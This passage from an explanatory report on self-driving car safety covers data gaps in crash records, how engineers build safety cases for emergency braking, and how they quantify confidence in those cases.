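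When an indicator rises, the company can restrict what the cars do until it has found the cause. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents. According to the filing with NHTSA (2026), it began updating the software on June 16 and started to return to freeways on June 25. But it left the cars in service while it prepared the fix for the school-bus problem. Austin's school district had asked it to stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off. That would have meant losing a few hours of service a day in a small part of the city, which seems reasonable while nobody knew whether the fix worked.

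### Missing data

Gaps in a record usually make it look better than it is, and objects that a car's sensors missed are only one source of them. Evidence about the school buses came largely from cameras that some districts had mounted on them. A district without cameras would have reported few violations, if any, from the same cars. NHTSA allowed for such gaps in 2025, when it considered it highly likely, given how far the fleet drives, that earlier incidents had gone unreported.

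Some gaps instead make human drivers look better in a plain count of crashes, because people don't report many of their minor crashes while Waymo has to report any contact. This is one reason to concentrate on injuries. The serious-injury figure has its own gap, since Waymo relies on police reports for it and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report by the time of publication. There are only about three confirmed cases, so if three unknown ones also turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95% to 90%. An assessor can do this kind of calculation for any gap of known size, and so should ask for the number of unknown cases.

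When nobody knows how many events are missing from a record, two sources that find events independently can help estimate the number. Suppose bus cameras record 20 illegal passes, the company's logs contain 30, and 15 appear in both. The logs contain 15 of the 20 passes the cameras recorded, or 75%. If they contain the same share of all passes, the true total is about 40, although the two sources together contain only 35. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same events, such as passes in heavy rain, when the cameras' view is poor and the car may not recognise the bus.

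Companies also differ in how well they record crashes, so a low count from one manufacturer may mean safer cars or poorer records, as Tesla's uneven crash records illustrate. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large-scale expansion, although his institute's study favoured Waymo. Regulators could partly address this by requiring every company to report miles driven by city, road type and software version, along with violations that ended without contact.

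## Building the safety case and judging confidence in it

A fleet's record can show that its cars have injured few people, but it doesn't explain why, and it is weak evidence about the next software version. Engineers therefore combine the record with the specification, the sensor tests and the error limits in one argument, called a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) recounts that Britain introduced safety cases after a government committee found in the 1970s that prescribing particular measures had led companies to comply without thinking. Under the new system, companies had to assess their own risks and justify their own safety measures, and somebody had to judge whether the justification was good enough.

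### A safety case for emergency braking

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a system and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its emergency braking is acceptably safe for pedestrians on city streets at 10 to 73 km/h. The context of this claim includes the speed range, a description of the streets and weather, and a definition of a pedestrian. Using the limits from the earlier illustrations, engineers might support it with five sub-claims:

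| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification covers the hazardous situations that the car will meet | Hazard analysis and a low estimated rate of new kinds of event | The streets stay as they were during the search |
| 2. Perception misses a pedestrian in at most one of 100,000 dangerous encounters | 300,000 independent test encounters without a miss | The test encounters resemble those on the road |
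| 3. Once the software commands an emergency stop, the car stops within the calculated distance | Track tests | Brakes and tyres perform as they did on the track |
| 4. The car makes at most one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours of driving without such a stop | The logs contain every needless stop |
| 5. The manufacturer will find and correct new problems quickly enough | A monitoring plan and a history of earlier repairs | Updates make nothing else worse |

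Setting the argument out like this makes some gaps easy to spot. For instance, none of the sub-claims covers a camera that loses power, so a real safety case would need another branch for hardware faults.

### Context, evidence and inference

The table shows how the claims connect but not why the connections should be trusted. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a method by Hawkins and colleagues that identifies three places where an argument relies on assertion: its context, evidence and inference. Any of the three sources of uncertainty can weaken the argument at any of these places, but the braking example has a typical doubt for each place.

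In the context, the manufacturer claims that its description of streets and pedestrians matches the real ones. Uncertainty in the environment weakens this claim. For example, if the manufacturer defines a pedestrian as someone walking or standing, the definition excludes a person on an electric scooter, and the other claims don't apply to that person.

Using the 300,000 encounters as evidence assumes that they happened as recorded. The record depends on sensors and labellers, and both can miss someone in a dark coat. If they do, the test records a missed pedestrian as an empty road.

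The inference is that the five sub-claims together are enough. Uncertainty about the technical system weakens this inference, because nothing in the table requires the software to command a stop after it detects someone. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman early and the brakes worked, but the software failed to predict her path. A safety case with these five sub-claims would not have covered that failure.

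Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate confidence argument at each marked place, giving reasons to believe the assertion, listing the remaining doubts and explaining why they are too small to matter. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, mark six such places around a single learned component: its safety requirements, operating environment, trained model, development data, test data and verification results. They also want a separate assurance team to collect its own difficult and rare test cases and keep them from the developers until the model is final. One of their examples requires "sufficient samples" of pedestrians pushing bicycles in the training data, but how many are sufficient is still a matter of judgement.

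### Why a narrow confidence interval can mislead

Burton and Herd distinguish four levels of uncertainty, which they take from the economist Sheila Dow:

| Level | Subject of the uncertainty | Braking example | How engineers can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random variation | The brakes come on slightly earlier or later in each run | A variance |
| 2 | Statistical confidence | How low a miss rate the 300,000 encounters support | A confidence interval |
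| 3 | Completeness of the evidence | Whether the encounters include enough wet nights | A subjective estimate |
| 4 | Knowledge of the underlying structure | Whether anyone knows what makes a person hard to detect | A rough ranking at best |

If the network has no misses in 300,000 encounters, the zero-failure bound puts its miss rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But suppose the manufacturer recorded those encounters before electric scooters became common, and scooter riders now account for one in 1,000 encounters. If the network misses a tenth of these riders, they alone produce a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

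If the manufacturer extends the test to three million encounters from the same old recordings, still without a miss, the upper bound falls to 1 in a million, and the real rate is a hundred times that. The extra data has made the result at the second level more precise but has not corrected the mistake at the fourth level. A confidence interval is valid only if the sample comes from the population that matters, and the calculation cannot check whether it does.

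Burton and Herd hold that an argument deserves high confidence only if uncertainty is no more than "mild" at every level, meaning that engineers know enough to make a precise judgement. They doubt that complex systems can meet this standard unless manufacturers also restrict the conditions of use. One remedy they suggest is to require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, which would cover the scooter rider without anyone having to define a pedestrian completely. The car might then make more needless stops for things like paper bags, so sub-claim 4 would need new evidence.

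### From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. This is a degree of belief and doesn't mean that the brakes work 95% of the time. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five sub-claims are true is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

With twenty such premises, confidence is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the assessor cannot assume the premises are independent, adding up the doubts still gives a minimum confidence. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so confidence is at least 75%. Twenty add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. In both cases, confidence could be as high as 95% if all the doubts have the same cause, so that the premises are either all true or all false.

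In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to a seven-part fragment of an argument that an AI system would not add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. They expect that level to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more parts.

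Bayesian networks can represent doubts that share a cause. Each claim is a node with a probability, and arrows show which claims affect which. Suppose sub-claims 1 and 2 both depend on the same recordings, which have a 5% chance of being unreliable, and both sub-claims fail only in that case. Confidence that both are true is then 95%, whereas multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give about 90%.

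The network also needs other numbers. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the assessor estimates how much a false premise should reduce belief in the conclusion, and how likely the conclusion is to be false even when every premise is true. The assessor can use the second number to record doubt about the inference, but usually has to estimate it without data.

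Dempster-Shafer belief functions, like subjective logic, separate disbelief from ignorance. An assessor who knows of strong evidence on both sides and one who has seen no evidence might each give a claim a probability of 50%, but their belief functions would differ. The distinction is useful to a manufacturer because a lack of evidence calls for more tests, while strong evidence against the claim may call for a different design. However, making the distinction requires more judgements from the assessor.

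Engineers can avoid probabilities of this kind by counting the doubts they eliminate. In the approach of Goodenough and colleagues, they list the reasons to doubt a claim and try to remove each one. If they remove nine out of twelve, they write the result as 9|12, which is a count, not a 75% probability. The three remaining doubts are then easy to find. But this count, like the count of new kinds of hazardous event, depends on how finely the team divides the items it counts. It also leaves out doubts that nobody raised.

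### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, introduces numbers only late in the assessment. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they judge confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, a search for objections, and the remaining risks.

Reviewers first check that each conclusion follows from its premises. A "side claim" records the conditions a step depends on. For sub-claim 2, one side claim would be that the 300,000 encounters are independent.

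They also ask whether each piece of evidence could tell a good system from a bad one. For evidence $E$ and claim $C$, one measure is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

A network with a tenth of the permitted miss rate has a 74% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a miss, and one exactly at the limit has a 5% chance, so the better network is about 15 times as likely to produce this result. A signed form confirming that the team held its review meetings is much weaker evidence. If 95% of good teams and 90% of bad ones produce such a form, a good team is only 1.06 times as likely to produce it as a bad one, and a hundred pages of similar forms may add very little.

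Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. "The labellers overlooked people in dark clothing" is a defeater for sub-claim 2. The engineers have to refute it, for instance by having other people relabel a sample, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, relates confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

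The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Taken literally, this seems unachievable for a car on open roads, where a new kind of vehicle may appear next year. Searching for defeaters is still valuable because it gives reviewers a reason to look for the missing sub-claim about the decision to brake.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, argues that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break a claim down completely. Its framework divides development into requirements, verification and the period after deployment, then checks each phase under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. A checklist like this makes it harder to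 forget a known topic, but it can't show that the team has found everything relevant under each heading.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's newer calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby previously proposed calculating confidence in an argument by multiplying the confidence in its sub-claims or adding the doubts about them. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because the calculated confidence always falls as the argument grows, regardless of why it has several sub-claims. They now choose a formula based on why the sub-claims are there.

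If two independent methods support the same claim, the doubt remaining after each can be multiplied. In one example, testing makes an assessor 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code makes the assessor 90% confident of the same claim. The combined doubt is $5\% \times 10\% = 0.5\%$, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, the assessor's confidence that the two methods are independent, and get about 89.5%.

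This last step is too harsh, since the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the methods are not independent, the assessor still has that 95%, so the result should be $0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\%$, or about 99%.

When sub-claims cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each sub-claim, weighted by its hazard's share of the risk. For confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in hazards that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, the average is 90.5%. This is the share of the total risk that the evidence can be expected to cover. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all three hazards are under control is the product of the three confidences, or 68%.

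The newer method still uses the older formulas for some arguments in which every step has to succeed. The braking example seems to be one of these, because one false sub-claim is enough to undermine its conclusion. The newer method therefore doesn't improve on the 77%.

### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, reviewed twelve proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples that gave implausible answers and found them for nine of the twelve proposals.

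Some methods hid missing evidence. For example, if engineers average their confidence over 21 equally weighted hazards, with complete evidence for 20 and none for the last, the average is still 95%. Some results also depended on how engineers divided up the hazards. If they list each of the 20 well-supported hazards as two, the average rises to 98%, even though they have no new evidence and the last hazard is as dangerous as before.

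Only two of the methods had been tested on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When they judged the same argument again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the method's answers differed from theirs by 0.7 to 1.1. This similarity is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the method on the same students' answers. In the other study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and then said whether they thought the approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but their opinions don't show that the assessments would be more accurate.

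Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They ask for controlled experiments or historical studies, since more worked examples would not be enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their newer method. Their formula for separate hazards would also give 95% when one of 21 has no evidence. But their method checks the case's logic before any calculation, and a single hazard without evidence makes the whole case unsound. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* reserves the numbers mainly for judging residual doubts and for less critical systems, where a company may accept somewhat less confidence to save work.

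They also point out that words can mislead, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. But they accept that numbers did harm before the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on low risk estimates while engineers worried that the seals would fail in the cold. The logical check is a good answer to the problem of missing evidence, but it doesn't supply the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Nobody can easily run those experiments, because a claim such as "acceptably safe" rarely turns out to be plainly true or false.

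Barrett and colleagues try to make the estimates less dependent on individual assessors by having language models act as a panel of experts. Others can then repeat the process and read the reasoning. The estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models learned the same mistakes from similar data.

### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway also questioned whether anyone could spare the effort for methods that need several judgements at every step. Diemert and Weber estimated that effort for three such methods: Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network, a Dempster-Shafer method, and their own method, Certus. In Certus, assessors choose among nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain" and write rules for combining them.

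Diemert and Weber modelled an argument as a regular tree and based its size on six published cases, including one for the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The published cases had between 261 and 503 elements, and the model has about 357. In the worst case, the assessor makes every possible decision by hand. In the average case, software supplies default settings for four out of five steps.

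| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The hours depend on Diemert and Weber's guesses that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about the argument takes 30 seconds, and they call the totals rough illustrations. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longest mainly because it needs two judgements, or ten minutes, for each piece of evidence. If an assessor could make both in five minutes, its total would fall to about 15 hours. The difference between Certus and the Bayesian network is too small to mean much. Diemert works for a company that sells tools for managing safety cases.

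Even 26 hours of work is little compared with collecting 300,000 test encounters. But a manufacturer that updates its software every few weeks would have to repeat some of those hours of work each time, and the estimate leaves out writing the argument and gathering the evidence.

Practitioners mostly use simpler methods. Diemert, Weber and a colleague had earlier interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. They most commonly gained confidence through peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists, and they preferred qualitative methods to calculated ones. Extra effort was a key barrier to adopting formal methods, but the interviewees also doubted whether the results were trustworthy. Faster software would reduce the effort but would not resolve that doubt. The interviews do not show whether the practitioners' confidence in their assurance cases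 was justified.

### What the standards leave to judgement

ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria and an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that can justify a criterion: the new system should be at least as safe as the existing one, its benefits should outweigh any new risks, its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or it should add very little to the lowest natural death rate. These principles can conflict, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend the choice. For example, a car that causes half as many deaths as human drivers is safer than the existing system, but its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable if a cheap sensor would halve the deaths again.

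ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a safety process for AI components. The process includes an assurance argument, two-way links between safety requirements and data requirements, monitoring in operation, and renewed approval after any modification, but engineers still have to set the numerical values.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how hard this is in an example they describe as a proof of concept. Their component checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain and updates its answer at least five times a second. They require at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If every update counts as a classification, five updates a second produce 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The accuracy requirement would then allow 1,800 errors, although the other requirement allows only one. An assessor would need to know which events the engineers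 meant to count.

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, covers each stage from requirements to deployment and provides argument patterns for each. According to the guidance, claims about a learned component make sense only in the context of the wider system and its environment. Chen and colleagues note that producing the evidence is still complex and largely manual, and that AMLAS doesn't fully cover systems that keep learning in operation.

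UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address. The standard also requires indicators that can reveal after release that a claim in the case is no longer true. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology or set a numerical limit on risk.

These documents are not laws, although regulators and customers can require companies to follow them. Binding rules may leave the same choices open. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, and the regulation's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation is only indicative. A manufacturer that adopts this figure must still decide how much evidence is enough to show that its vehicles meet it.

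### Signs of a weak case

An assessor can quickly test any calculated confidence by removing an important piece of evidence and recalculating. If removing the test results for pedestrians at night lowers the total only from 96% to 95%, the total doesn't adequately reflect the gap in the evidence. The assessor can make a similar check without numbers by asking the engineers which test result would have stopped the release. If they can't name one, the tests may have had little influence on the decision.

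A long list of objections, all with satisfactory answers, should also make an assessor suspicious. A serious search for defeaters usually forces the team to narrow some claims, repeat tests or change the design, and the safety case's revision history should show this. Small doubts also need to be added up, because twenty residual doubts may each look negligible at 1% but could together amount to 20%.

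Assumptions are weak when nobody checks them in operation. An assumption about "normal weather" with no measurement attached, for example, can become false without anyone noticing. If the manufacturer assumes that test encounters resemble those on the road, it could track the share of encounters that happen in rain and set a value at which it will revisit the safety case. Somebody needs the authority to restrict the cars when the share passes that value.

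The assessor should also compare the dates and software versions in the evidence with those of the cars on the road. Lee and colleagues warn that an outside supplier may update an AI model without notice. A carmaker that buys its perception software could then have a complete, carefully reviewed safety case for a version its cars no longer run.
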